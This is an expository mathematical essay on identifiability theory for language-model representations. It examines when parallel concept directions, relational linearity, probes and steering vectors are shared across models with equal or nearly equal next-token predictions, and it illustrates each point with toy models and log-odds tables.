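The definition allows $\beta$ to be negative, whereas Park and colleagues require the multiples to be positive when they define a concept's direction. This makes little difference, because the same $\beta$ appears in the geometry and in the log-odds. The distribution therefore also fixes the sign of $\beta$, as long as the log-odds are not all zero.

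Exact proportionality over every text is unlikely to hold in real language. For example, a text about chess that ends "she moved her bishop to protect the" could make "queen" much more likely than "king", or the reverse, with little effect on the relative probability of "man" and "woman". One such text is enough to rule out exact parallelism in $\mathcal N$. The lemma covers only exact equality, so approximate alignment, such as Park and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2, needs a separate argument.

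### Parallel only where it affects predictions

We can now give the two-dimensional model a third coordinate. Let it be 0 in all three embeddings, 5 in the king–queen difference, −5 in the man–woman difference and 0 in the king–man difference. The first two differences become

$$(1,0,5)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2,0,-5)$$

Every embedding has a zero in the third place, so the predictions stay the same. But the cosine similarity of the two differences has fallen from 1 to

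$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 5\cdot(-5)}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{29}} \approx -0.84$$

The vectors are now about 147 degrees apart, so anyone who looked for a gender direction by comparing the full vectors would conclude that this model has none.

In the new model, $\mathcal N$ is the plane of the first two coordinates. Projecting onto it gives $(1,0,0)$ and $(2,0,0)$, which are parallel, as Lemma 8 requires.

Theorem 15 of Marconato and colleagues gives the general result for two models with the same next-token distribution. If $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are vectors in the span of the first model's unembedding differences, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma'$ are the corresponding vectors in the second, then $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are parallel in $\mathcal N$ if and only if $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma'$ are parallel in $\tilde{\mathcal N}$. For differences between tokens, this follows from Lemma 8, since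 both models have the same log-odds. For other vectors, it follows from extended linear equivalence, which gives $P_{\mathcal N}\gamma = N P_{\tilde{\mathcal N}}\tilde\gamma$. The map $N$ is invertible between the two subspaces and takes a multiple of a vector to the same multiple of its image.

The theorem does not guarantee that models share ordinary parallelism, a stronger property that holds in the whole space. If two differences are parallel in one model's whole space, their projections onto $\mathcal N$ are also parallel, and by the theorem the corresponding projections are parallel in all the other models. But the theorem does not constrain the vectors' components outside $\tilde{\mathcal N}$, so the full vectors in those models may not be parallel. The exception is when two models have the same dimension and satisfy the diversity condition, because $\mathcal N$ and $\tilde{\mathcal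 N}$ are then the whole space and the models share ordinary parallelism too.

The same reasoning works for embeddings, with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged. Two differences between embeddings, $f(s_1)-f(s_0)$ and $f(s_3)-f(s_2)$, are parallel in $\mathcal M$ exactly when changing the text from $s_0$ to $s_1$ shifts the log-odds of each pair of tokens by a multiple of the shift from $s_2$ to $s_3$, with the same multiple for every pair. This form matters for steering vectors, which researchers often compute from pairs of texts.

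### When no model has the parallel pair

Now replace one row of the table and leave the others alone. Let log(man/woman) be $2$, $-1$ and $3$ after the three texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(king/queen) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| log(man/woman) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| log(king/man) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives $2$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-3$. No single $\beta$ fits all three, so by Lemma 8 the two gender differences are not parallel in $\mathcal N$ in any model of this distribution. They can't be parallel in the whole space either, because that would make them parallel in $\mathcal N$.

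The effective complexity, which is the number of linearly independent rows in such a table, has also changed from 2 to 3. The man–woman row was previously a multiple of the king–queen row, but now all three rows are independent. No two-dimensional model can therefore make these predictions, but a three-dimensional model can. For example, its text embeddings can be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, with the rows of the table as the unembedding differences.

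Parallelism is lost because the rows for the two pairs are not proportional, not because of the extra dimension. If log(man/woman) were $2$, $5$ and $0$ instead, the row would be twice the king–queen row plus the king–man row, and the effective complexity would stay at 2. The original embeddings would still work, with $(2,1)$ as the man–woman difference. But $(2,1)$ is not a multiple of the king–queen difference, $(1,0)$, so this distribution also has no model in which the two differences are parallel. Parallelism is also possible when the effective complexity is large, provided that the two rows are proportional.

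### Relations as affine maps

Many of the concepts that interest researchers, such as whether a text is in English or whether Rome is the capital of Italy, are not differences between two words. To study whether models represent such concepts linearly, Marconato and colleagues use relational linearity. This represents things by vectors and a relation by a matrix, so that multiplying the vector for "Rome" by the matrix for "is the capital of" gives the vector for "Italy". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton in 2000.

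*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, applied the idea to transformers. Their method predicts the network's final-layer output by multiplying the subject's vector at an intermediate layer by a matrix and adding a constant vector. The matrix is an average of the network's local linear approximations at several example subjects. The method also scales up the part that depends on the subject, because otherwise the constant dominates and the prediction is much the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues found that both the matrix and the constant are necessary, so the map is affine rather than strictly linear. The method worked for many relations but not for some others, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

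Marconato and colleagues change the definition so that it uses only final-layer vectors, which their theorems cover. Write $sq$ for a text $s$ followed by a query $q$, such as "What is the written language?". Choose a subspace $\Gamma$ of $\mathcal G$ that contains the relevant unembedding differences, for instance those between the names of languages. The model linearly represents $q$ on $\Gamma$ if there are a matrix $A_q$ and a vector $a_q$ such that, for every text $s$,

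$$P_\Gamma f(sq) = P_\Gamma\big(A_q f(s) + a_q\big)$$

In the directions that matter for the answer, the embedding of the text with the query is then an affine function of the embedding of the text alone. It is often easier to think about this one direction at a time. The equation holds if and only if, for every $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$,

$$\gamma\cdot f(sq) = \big(A_q^\top\gamma\big)\cdot f(s) + \gamma\cdot a_q$$

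The left side measures the embedding after the query, and the right side measures the embedding before the query and adds a constant. The vectors $A_q^\top\gamma$ form a subspace, $\Gamma_q$, which consists of the directions in $f(s)$ that the formula uses to answer the query.

There is no general reason for a model to have this property. A transformer computes $f(sq)$ from the whole text, not from $f(s)$, so it can use information about $s$ that may not be needed to predict the token right after $s$. If the final embedding $f(s)$ doesn't contain the answer to the query, no matrix can extract it.

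In the toy language with the first table, suppose $q$ is a correction such as "sorry, the opposite sex, the", which reverses the sign of log(king/queen). The log-odds after the three texts followed by $q$ are then $-1$, $-2$ and $1$. If $\Gamma$ is the line through $(1,0)$, the definition holds with $A_q$ equal to minus the identity and $a_q = 0$, and $\Gamma_q$ is the same line.

Three texts are too few to test this, because an affine function of two coordinates can take any three values at three points that do not lie on a line. We therefore add a fourth text with the embedding $(4,-1)$, for which the three log-odds are 4, 8 and $-1$. This embedding is the sum of the first two minus the third, so any affine function's value at the fourth text must be the sum of its first two values minus its third. That gives $-1 - 2 - 1 = -4$, which matches the reversed value of 4. Any other value after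 the query would have shown that the two-dimensional model does not represent $q$ linearly on this line.

Some queries satisfy the definition trivially. Marconato and colleagues consider instructions such as "Whatever follows reply with 42", after which the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the earlier text. Every model represents such a query linearly, with $A_q = 0$ and $a_q = f(q)$. They also consider paraphrases, meaning two wordings of a question that always give proportional log-odds between their respective answers. Under a condition on the spans involved, an invertible linear map relates the embeddings after one wording to those after the other in the relevant directions, so if a model represents one wording linearly, it also represents the other linearly. Real models may not treat two wordings as paraphrases in this strict sense. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2026 study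 by Valer and colleagues in which relational linearity varied with the phrasing.

### From relations to subspaces, probes and steering

Marconato and colleagues use relational linearity to derive versions of the more familiar linear properties. The first concerns subspaces. A model linearly represents a subspace $\Gamma'$ relative to a query $q$ if, for every pair of tokens whose unembedding difference lies in $\Gamma'$, there is a vector $\gamma$ in $\mathcal G$ such that, for all texts,

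$$\big(g(y_j)-g(y_i)\big)\cdot f(s) = \gamma\cdot\big(f(sq)-a_q\big)$$

For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "Rome" and "Roma" might measure, before the question "Is written in English or Italian?", what the difference between the unembeddings of its answers measures after it. The property holds for the subspace $\Gamma_q$ whenever a model linearly represents $q$ on $\Gamma$ and $\Gamma_q$ lies in $\mathcal G$. By the definition of $\Gamma_q$, a difference in it has the form $A_q^\top\gamma$ for some $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$. Its dot product with $f(s)$ is then $\gamma\cdot A_q f(s)$, which equals $\gamma\cdot(f(sq)-a_q)$ by relational linearity.

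In the two-dimensional toy model, both gender differences lie in $\Gamma_q$. So before the correction, log(king/queen) is $-1$ times log(king/queen) after it, and log(man/woman) is $-2$ times log(king/queen) after it. Pairs with parallel differences give answers to the same query, up to scale.

A linear probe is a similar case. Let $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ be the possible answers to $q$, and consider the model's probabilities for them after $sq$, rescaled so that they sum to one. The model can be linearly probed for $q$ if there are weight vectors $w_i$ and constants $b_i$ such that a softmax over the scores $w_i\cdot f(s)+b_i$ gives exactly these probabilities for every text. If the model linearly represents $q$ on a subspace that contains all the differences $g(y_i)-g(y_j)$, then the following choice works:

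$$w_i = A_q^\top g(y_i),\qquad b_i = a_q\cdot g(y_i)$$

The proof compares log-odds. After the query, the log-odds of $y_i$ against $y_j$ are $(g(y_i)-g(y_j))\cdot f(sq)$. Relational linearity lets us replace $f(sq)$ with $A_q f(s)+a_q$, which gives $(w_i-w_j)\cdot f(s)+b_i-b_j$. These are the probe's log-odds, and log-odds determine the probabilities within the set of answers. In the toy model, the answers are "king" and "queen", and the second text has the embedding $(2,1)$. The probe gives log-odds of $-2$, or a probability of 12 percent for "king", without running the model on the correction.

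Researchers usually fit probes to human labels, but this probe's target is the model's own answer to a question, whether or not that answer is correct. It must also match the probabilities exactly, whereas most experiments only test whether a probe puts texts on the right side of a boundary.

Steering involves several queries, because the aim is to find a vector $v$ that, when added to $f(s)$, changes the answer the affine formula gives to one query $q_0$ but not its answers to the queries $q_1,\dots,q_m$. Marconato and colleagues give the example of switching the answer to "Is the previous sentence written in English?" without changing the answers about whether the sentence is in Italian or contains a plus sign. Such a vector must be orthogonal to $\Gamma_{q_1},\dots,\Gamma_{q_m}$ but not to $\Gamma_{q_0}$. It exists exactly when $\Gamma_{q_0}$ is not contained in the span of the other subspaces.

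Their Proposition 19 states a condition that is too weak, because it uses the union of the other subspaces instead of their span. Suppose that one query depends on the first coordinate of a two-dimensional embedding, another on the second, and $q_0$ on the sum of the two. The line for $q_0$ is not in the union of the other two lines, but the sum cannot change while both coordinates stay fixed. The result is correct if the union is replaced by the span.

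### The all-or-none theorem

Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues gives conditions under which relational linearity carries over to every model with the same predictions. Suppose that $(f,g)$ linearly represents $q$ on $\Gamma$, and that

$$\Gamma\subseteq\mathcal N\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Gamma_q\subseteq\mathcal M$$

Then every model $(\tilde f,\tilde g)$ with the same next-token distribution linearly represents $q$ on the subspace $\tilde\Gamma = \operatorname{Im}(N^+P_\Gamma)$ of $\tilde{\mathcal N}$. Here $N$ is the matrix that relates the two models' unembedding differences, and $N^+$ is its pseudo-inverse. The proof also shows that $\tilde\Gamma_q$ lies in $\tilde{\mathcal M}$, so the second model meets the same two conditions and the theorem also applies in the other direction. Under these conditions, either all models with a given distribution have relational linearity or none do.

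The published proof manipulates projectors and pseudo-inverses for about a page. There is a shorter way to see the result, which is to turn both sides of the one-direction equation into log-odds. On the left, $\gamma$ lies in $\mathcal N$ and hence in $\mathcal G$, so it is a weighted sum of unembedding differences. Its dot product with $f(sq)$ is the same weighted sum of log-odds after $sq$. On the right, $A_q^\top\gamma$ lies in $\mathcal M$, which is the projection of $\mathcal G$ onto $\mathcal F$. It is therefore the projection of some vector in $\mathcal G$, and it has the same dot product with every embedding as that vector does. So the right side is a weighted sum of log-odds after $s$, plus a constant. The equation has become

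$$\sum_k c_k \log\frac{p(y_k\mid sq)}{p(y_0\mid sq)} = \sum_k d_k\log\frac{p(y_k\mid s)}{p(y_0\mid s)} + \text{constant}$$

with weights $c_k$ and $d_k$ that do not depend on $s$. This equation is about the distribution alone. Any other model with the same distribution satisfies it too, and can express both sums as dot products with its own vectors. In the toy language, it is simply the rule that the correction reverses the sign of log(king/queen).

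According to Marconato and colleagues, the results for subspaces and probes follow as well. However, models can share the subspace property vacuously. In the three-dimensional model with differences $(1,0,5)$ and $(2,0,-5)$, the subspace $\tilde\Gamma_q$ is the line through $(1,0,0)$. No difference between two of the four words lies on this line, including the two gender differences, so the model represents the subspace linearly only because there are no pairs to check. The probe still predicts the answer to the query from the first coordinate of the embedding, as before.

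### What the two conditions exclude

The condition on $\Gamma_q$ rules out answers that come from a part of the embedding with no effect on the next token. Suppose that appending a different query, $q'$, to the four texts gives log(king/queen) values of $0$, $0$, $0$ and $6$. An affine function of the two-dimensional embeddings that gives $0$ for the first three texts must give $0+0-0=0$ for the fourth, so the two-dimensional model does not represent $q'$ linearly.

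We can now give the embeddings of the four texts a third coordinate with the values $0$, $0$, $0$ and $6$, and set this coordinate to zero in every unembedding. The predictions remain the same, but the answer to $q'$ is now stored in the third coordinate. A matrix that moves the third coordinate to the first satisfies the definition of relational linearity, so the new model has the property even though the equivalent original model lacks it. The theorem does not apply because $\Gamma_{q'}$ is the third axis, which lies outside $\mathcal M$. Marconato and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the unused components of one model are the squares of the other model's components. A linear relation in the first model then becomes quadratic in the second.

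This case may arise in practice, because facts about a text that have no bearing on its next word may matter a great deal once someone asks about them. If a network happens to store such a fact in an unused part of its final embedding, a probe can find it there, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it in another network with the same predictions.

The condition that $\Gamma$ be contained in $\mathcal N$ matters less, because projecting $\Gamma$ onto $\mathcal N$ leaves the dot products with the embeddings unchanged, so one can apply the theorem to the projected subspace instead. If $\Gamma$ is not contained in $\mathcal N$, its vectors all have a zero dot product with every embedding only if $\Gamma$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal N$. Marconato and colleagues say in a footnote that this happens whenever $\Gamma$ is not contained in $\mathcal N$, so that relational linearity would hold trivially.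 In the model with the difference $(1,0,5)$, the line through $(0,0,1)$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal N$, since all the embeddings have a zero in the third place. The line through $(1,0,5)$ is not contained in $\mathcal N$ either, but the dot products of $(1,0,5)$ with the embeddings are the log-odds of "king" against "queen", which are not zero.

If a model satisfies the diversity condition, $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ are both the whole space, so the two conditions hold. If such a model represents a query linearly, so do all equivalent models, including wider ones that are not diverse themselves.

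The theorem does not extend to intermediate layers under any choice of $\Gamma$. Rohweder and colleagues ask whether the relations that Hernandez and colleagues measured reflect what a model has learned or only its particular way of encoding its predictions. They write that existing results "point to the former", citing the all-or-none theorem. But both their method and that of Hernandez and colleagues start from the subject's vector at an intermediate layer. Predictions constrain those vectors even less than the final ones, so the theorem does not establish whether models with the same predictions share the intermediate-layer result.

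### Parallel vectors that the theorem does not predict

If only shared properties appeared consistently across models, we would expect to see parallelism in $\mathcal N$ but not, in general, in the raw vectors. Marconato and colleagues point out that published plots do show parallel lines in the raw vectors. Researchers often draw such plots with principal component analysis, which displays vectors along the directions in which they vary most, whether or not those directions affect predictions. If we replaced the 5 and $-5$ in the toy model with 500 and $-500$, the plot would show almost nothing but the unused third coordinate, and the parallel pair would be invisible. The parallel lines in published plots of this kind therefore suggest that trained models contain little of the distortion that the theorem permits.

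The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because one of the two plots that Marconato and colleagues cite shows word2vec vectors, which come from a model outside the theorem's scope. They see two possible explanations for the pattern, if it is real. Developers may happen to choose dimensions for which the diversity condition holds, in which case equivalent models of the same dimension share ordinary parallelism. Alternatively, the training algorithm or the architecture may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others, for reasons that their theorem does not cover.

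## Why does sharing a property not explain its presence?

The previous section gave two tables of log-odds for the same four words. In every model of the first table, the king–queen and man–woman differences are parallel in $\mathcal N$. In every model of the second, they are not. Both tables satisfy the all-or-none theorem, which for a linear property $L$ has the form

$$\text{for every distribution } p:\quad \text{all models of } p \text{ have } L, \ \text{ or no model of } p \text{ has } L$$

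The theorem divides distributions into two groups but doesn't establish how large either one is. It would still be true if no model of any distribution had $L$.

Researchers have found linear properties, at least approximate ones, in particular models. Given one such finding, the theorem supports the conclusion that any model with exactly the same predictions has the property too. But this reasoning assumes that the first model has the property and doesn't explain why. The conclusion also applies to few models that anyone uses, because separately trained models make different predictions.

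Models with different distributions can differ a good deal in relational linearity. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested this property in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. They fitted a linear probe to predict the probabilities that each model gives to "past", "present" and "future" when asked about a text's tense, using only the text's vector. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual probabilities (0 for identical distributions) was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. This difference doesn't contradict the theorem, since the two models have different distributions, but the theorem can't explain it either.

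A property can also be present for an uninteresting reason. When Valer and colleagues asked Gemma whether statements were subjective or objective, it gave nearly the same probabilities for every statement, scoring 0.91 on their 0-to-1 scale for this kind of collapse. This is close to the trivial case of a query whose answer is the same after every text.

### How rare is parallelism without a cause?

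Lemma 8 of Marconato and colleagues makes it easy to work out how many distributions fall into each group, though they do not address this question. Suppose nothing constrains the log-odds. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the log-odds of "king" against "queen" after $n$ texts, and $v_1,\dots,v_n$ those of "man" against "woman". By the lemma, the two differences are parallel in $\mathcal N$ exactly when the row of $u$ values is a nonzero multiple of the row of $v$ values.

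With a single text, any two nonzero numbers are proportional. With two texts, the four numbers must satisfy

$$u_1v_2 = u_2v_1$$

so, in general, choosing three of them determines the fourth. The solutions form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. Such a surface has measure zero, which means that it takes up no volume, just as a plane takes up no volume in a room. If the four numbers come from any continuous probability density, the probability of exact proportionality is 0. Each further text adds another equation, for a total of $n-1$.

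A model with $d$ dimensions can't produce arbitrary rows, because it computes each row from a single vector of $d$ numbers. If the model is diverse, two such vectors are parallel when they satisfy $d-1$ independent equations, however many texts there are. For $m$ word pairs to share one direction, the number of equations is

$$(m-1)(d-1)$$

In Llama 3.1, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, ten word pairs with a common direction would have to satisfy 36,855 equations. The number falls to zero only when $d = 1$. For example, a model that ignores the text and always predicts words by their overall frequency has an effective complexity of 1. The log-odds between two words are the same for every text, so any two word pairs have proportional log-odds, provided the words in each pair differ in frequency. The differences for all such pairs are therefore parallel in $\mathcal N$, although the model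 has learned almost nothing about language.

Relational linearity is a coincidence of the same kind. Three texts were too few to test it in the two-dimensional toy model, and $d+1$ texts are generally too few in $d$ dimensions, because whatever the answers are, some affine function fits them. Each additional text adds an equation that unconstrained answers would almost surely violate. A good fit is therefore informative only if it extends to texts not used in the fitting, which is why Valer and colleagues fitted their probes on 80 percent of the sentences and tested them on the rest.

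All this concerns exact parallelism, but the alignment found in experiments is approximate. Approximate alignment does take up some volume, though very little in high dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. The chance that the similarity is then above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than one in 100 million.

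This calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely, which may be far from true in trained models. If a model's embeddings varied equally along ten directions and hardly at all along the rest, the cosine similarity between the rows of log-odds for two random word pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Comparing against random word pairs from the same model, as Park and colleagues did for LLaMA-2, therefore gives a better estimate of the similarity expected by chance than the formula does.

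Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway. So near-orthogonality between two unrelated concepts is poor evidence of anything the model has learned. Parallel differences are much better evidence, because differences between random vectors in these spaces are almost never parallel.

The measure-zero argument also does not show that linear structure is unlikely in language, because the log-odds of real text are not arbitrary numbers. Two arbitrary columns of numbers are almost never proportional, but a column of people's heights in centimetres is proportional to a column of the same heights in inches, because both record the same quantity. Similarly, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" and of "man" against "woman" might both record how strongly a text implies that the next person it mentions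 is male. That would be a reason for the rows to be proportional, but it is a claim about language that is not part of the theorem.

### Four premises

To get from the text that a model learns from to the parallel vectors that researchers find in it, an explanation needs four premises:

1. The data have the matching regularity in their log-odds, such as proportional rows for the two gender pairs.
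2. Trained models fit the data closely enough to reproduce that regularity.
3. The property is the same in all models that make the same predictions.
4. The components of the vectors that predictions leave free do not hide the property.

Identifiability can show that models share a linear property, but it doesn't explain why they have that property, so Marconato and colleagues leave the question of how linear properties emerge, "if they do at all", to future work.

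The first premise is hard to establish even in a simplified model of language. Jiang and colleagues consider pairs of tokens that differ in only one hidden concept, and contexts that leave that concept open. They assume that, for every such pair and context, the log-odds a model learns between the two tokens equal the log-odds of the concept itself. This holds for a well-fitted model if all the concepts are statistically independent, so that, for example, knowing a text is about royalty gives no information about gender. They then prove that the pairs' difference vectors are parallel, but only after projecting them onto the span of the embeddings of those contexts. The component removed by the projection may still affect predictions in contexts that settle the concept. They call the assumption of matching log-odds "stringent" for language, and give another argument, based on gradient descent,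 that does not need it.

A regularity in the data can't explain a model's representations if the model hasn't learned it. Lemma 8 is about the model's own probabilities, and the model that has learned only word frequencies has the same parallels whether or not the log-odds in real text are proportional. A good fit to the data may not be enough either, since Nielsen and colleagues describe two models with very similar predictions but very dissimilar vectors.

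The sharing premise matters because models with the same predictions can differ in some geometric properties, such as whether the unembedding directions for gender and for language are at right angles. If trained models consistently had such right angles, something about training or architecture would have to explain it. The theorem rules out differences in parallelism in $\mathcal N$ between models with the same predictions.

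Without the last premise, the property would be present in $\mathcal N$, but comparing the full vectors would not reveal it, as in the toy model whose gender differences were $(1,0,5)$ and $(2,0,-5)$.

Linear structure may also arise without depending on the data's log-odds. Jiang and colleagues report that it appeared in simulations even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random. If gradient descent produces linear structure whatever the exact probabilities, the first premise is unnecessary. The explanation would then cover models trained by gradient descent, but not necessarily other models that make the same predictions.

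### What plots of parallel vectors show

Marconato and colleagues consider the conjecture that researchers should find a property everywhere only if all equivalent models share it. This would give sharing a larger role, but even if it were true, it would not explain why a property is present, because it would only make sharing a necessary condition for finding the property everywhere. A property that no model has can also meet that condition.

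Published plots from principal component analysis show parallel lines. These lines are evidence against the conjecture, because the theorem does not guarantee parallelism in the full vectors. Large distortions would hide such lines, so Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small and that the vectors lie close to a proper subspace.

However, the inference works only if the distortion is concentrated in a few directions, as it is in the toy model with one idle coordinate. Suppose that 10,000 words vary along two useful directions with a variance of 1 each, and independently along 4,000 idle directions with a variance of 0.01 each. Each idle direction has much less variance than the useful ones, so PCA puts the useful ones on the axes. Two gender steps that both equal $(1,0)$ in the useful plane will look parallel in the plot. But the idle coordinates of each step have an expected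 squared length of $4{,}000\times 0.02 = 80$, so the cosine similarity of the full steps is typically within a few hundredths of 0. The word vectors are not close to the useful plane either, because the idle variance adds up to 40, compared with 2 for the useful directions. Parallel lines in a plot are therefore weaker evidence than cosine similarities between the full vectors.

As one explanation for the plots, Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition happens to hold in trained models. This would remove the conflict with the conjecture if the parallels were exact, but in trained models they are approximate. Even under diversity, two models with the same predictions can differ in whether they have approximate parallels. For example, suppose that two unembedding differences in a diverse model are $(1,0,0.01)$ and $(1,0,-0.01)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Multiplying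 the third coordinate of every unembedding by 1,000 and dividing the third coordinate of every embedding by 1,000 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the differences become $(1,0,10)$ and $(1,0,-10)$, with a cosine similarity of −0.98.

PCA depends on such choices of scale because, as Yao and colleagues point out, it needs an inner product to rank directions by variance. Rotating all the vectors or rescaling them uniformly leaves the leading directions essentially the same, but stretching one coordinate can change them. Diversity may therefore explain why equivalent models agree on exact parallels, but it can't explain why approximate parallels are so easy to see in plots.

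The other explanation is that the training algorithm or the architecture favours some of the equivalent models. This fits the plots better, because a bias towards short vectors, for example, could keep idle components small and limit extreme stretching. It would also undermine the conjecture, since researchers could then find a property in every trained model that many equivalent models lack. Restricting the conjecture to the equivalent models that training reaches could save it, but would make it nearly a tautology, because the properties found in all trained models are simply those that all trained models share.

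Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by generating artificial text whose table of log-odds has a small, known number of independent rows, then training models with far more dimensions than that on it. A model that fitted this text exactly could not be diverse, so if its full vectors still had parallel differences, diversity could not be the reason. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times because, as Yao and colleagues argue, geometry that can vary among equivalent models is evidence about more than one run only if it is stable across random seeds and repeated training.

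### Is invariance itself an explanation?

A defender of identifiability could object that this undervalues the theorems. If a property is the same in every equivalent model, it depends on what the model computes, not on how a particular network happens to store its vectors. In a footnote, Marconato and colleagues compare their conjecture to the principle of covariance in physics, which holds that physical laws should be expressible without reference to a particular coordinate system. On this view, invariance explains why linear structure appears in so many models.

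Invariance explains why equivalent models share a property, but not why they have it. If surveyors measure the distance between two towns on maps of the same scale but different orientations, they get the same answer because distance does not depend on orientation. But to explain why the towns are 30 kilometres apart, one would have to look at rivers, roads and history. Similarly, invariance explains why two models of the first table both have parallel gender differences, and why two models of the second table both lack them. It does not explain why the log-odds of a trained model should resemble the first table more than the second.

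Still, invariance narrows the search for that reason. If predictions determine whether a property is present, then the number of layers or the type of attention can affect it only by affecting the predictions. The question "Why did this network arrange its vectors like this?" becomes "Why are these log-odds proportional?". If the model fits its data well, that is largely a question about text, which linguists could investigate by counting words, without training a network. Marconato and colleagues suggest an answer, that symmetries in next-token probabilities "likely reflect regularities in human-produced text", but they offer it as motivation, and their proofs do not depend on it.

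Moving the question to the data leaves a gap, because Lemma 8 requires proportional log-odds after every possible text, including strings nobody has written, and the data give no probabilities for what follows those strings. Suppose that the log-odds of two word pairs are exactly proportional after the texts in the data, and that the embeddings of these texts span the same space as the embeddings of all texts. Let $w$ be the first unembedding difference minus $\beta$ times the second. By the softmax formula, $f(s)\cdot w = 0$ for every text $s$ in the data. Every other text's embedding is a weighted sum of these texts' embeddings, so its dot product with $w$ is also zero, and the proportionality extends to all texts. This is not guaranteed if the log-odds are only roughly proportional. A string whose embedding points mainly in a direction that ordinary texts barely use can then make "king"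 much more likely than "queen" and "man" much less likely than "woman".

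## Do the theorems apply to trained models, which match only approximately?

The all-or-none theorem requires two models to make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models never do. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi named this requirement as one of two obstacles to explaining similar representations by identifiability in their 2024 workshop paper, *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability*. The other is that models with similar and nearly optimal training losses can still have very dissimilar representations.

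The theorem supports two inferences about models that make the same predictions. If one model has a property, all of them do (the "all" claim), and if one lacks it, none of them has it (the "none" claim). The two claims are equivalent when the predictions match exactly, but when they match only approximately, one claim can hold without the other.

### Nearly equal predictions, different geometry

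The usual measure of the gap between two models' predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over texts:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p') = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

KL divergence is a natural measure of closeness because maximum-likelihood training minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. The training loss is this divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the model.

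Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence guarantees very little about representations. However small a divergence one asks for, there are two models that achieve it and whose embeddings no linear map relates. The proof works in any dimension $d \ge 2$ with at least $d+1$ tokens. A version with two dimensions and four words shows how it works. Let $\rho$ be a positive number, and give two models these unembeddings:

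| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| king | $\rho\,(1,0)$ | $\rho\,(1,0)$ |
| man | $\rho\,(0,1)$ | $\rho\,(0,1)$ |
| woman | $\rho\,(-1,0)$ | $\rho\,(0,-1)$ |
| queen | $\rho\,(0,-1)$ | $\rho\,(-1,0)$ |

Suppose there are four texts, each with a different correct next word. In both models, the embedding of a text has length 1 and points toward its correct word. Model B is therefore model A with "woman" and "queen" swapped, along with their texts.

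The correct word always gets a score of $\rho$, and the other three words get $0$, $0$ and $-\rho$ in some order. Both models thus give the correct word a probability of $e^\rho/(e^\rho+2+e^{-\rho})$, which approaches 1 as $\rho$ grows. They disagree only about how to divide the small remainder. For each of the four texts, the KL divergence is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}$$

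This is 0.033 when $\rho = 5$ and 0.00045 when $\rho = 10$. The embeddings do not depend on $\rho$, so they get no closer as the divergence shrinks. No matrix turns A's embeddings into B's, because a matrix that leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in place is the identity and can't move $(-1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$.

The linear property also differs between the models. In model A, the king–queen and man–woman differences are both $\rho\,(1,1)$. In model B they are $\rho\,(2,0)$ and $\rho\,(0,2)$, which are at right angles, and no invertible matrix can make them parallel. Both models satisfy the diversity condition, so idle coordinates do not explain this difference. Both the "all" claim and the "none" claim therefore fail when KL divergence is the measure of closeness.

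This happens because the theorems use log-odds, while the KL divergence weights each disagreement by the token's probability. After the text that calls for "king", the log-odds of "queen" against "woman" are $\rho$ in model A and $-\rho$ in model B. As $\rho$ increases, the gap grows without limit, but the probabilities of both words fall exponentially, so the disagreement contributes less and less to the KL divergence.

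If each text in the data is always followed by its correct word, the two models also have exactly the same training loss for every $\rho$, and this loss approaches zero. Minimizing the loss therefore does not favor either model. Nielsen and colleagues state this as a corollary for data in which each input has a single correct output. Language is less predictable, but most long passages occur only once in a training corpus, so each has only one continuation there.

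Ambiguous texts make the construction much harder. Suppose we add a text after which "king" and "queen" are equally likely and the other two words are not. Model A can represent this text with an embedding halfway between the two words, but Model B can't, because its vectors for "king" and "queen" point in opposite directions, and any embedding that scores them equally scores "man" or "woman" at least as high. Real text contains many such ambiguities, and they constrain many of the log-odds that the theorem leaves free, but only between tokens that are both plausible after some text in the data. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

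### Distances that do guarantee similarity

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that avoids the problem. For a reference token $y_0$, let $\psi_p(y)$ be the standard deviation, across texts, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$. The main part of the distance is

$$t_1 = \max_{y}\,\max_{z\in\{y,\,y_0\}}\; \mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(z\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)}-\frac{\log p'(z\mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]$$

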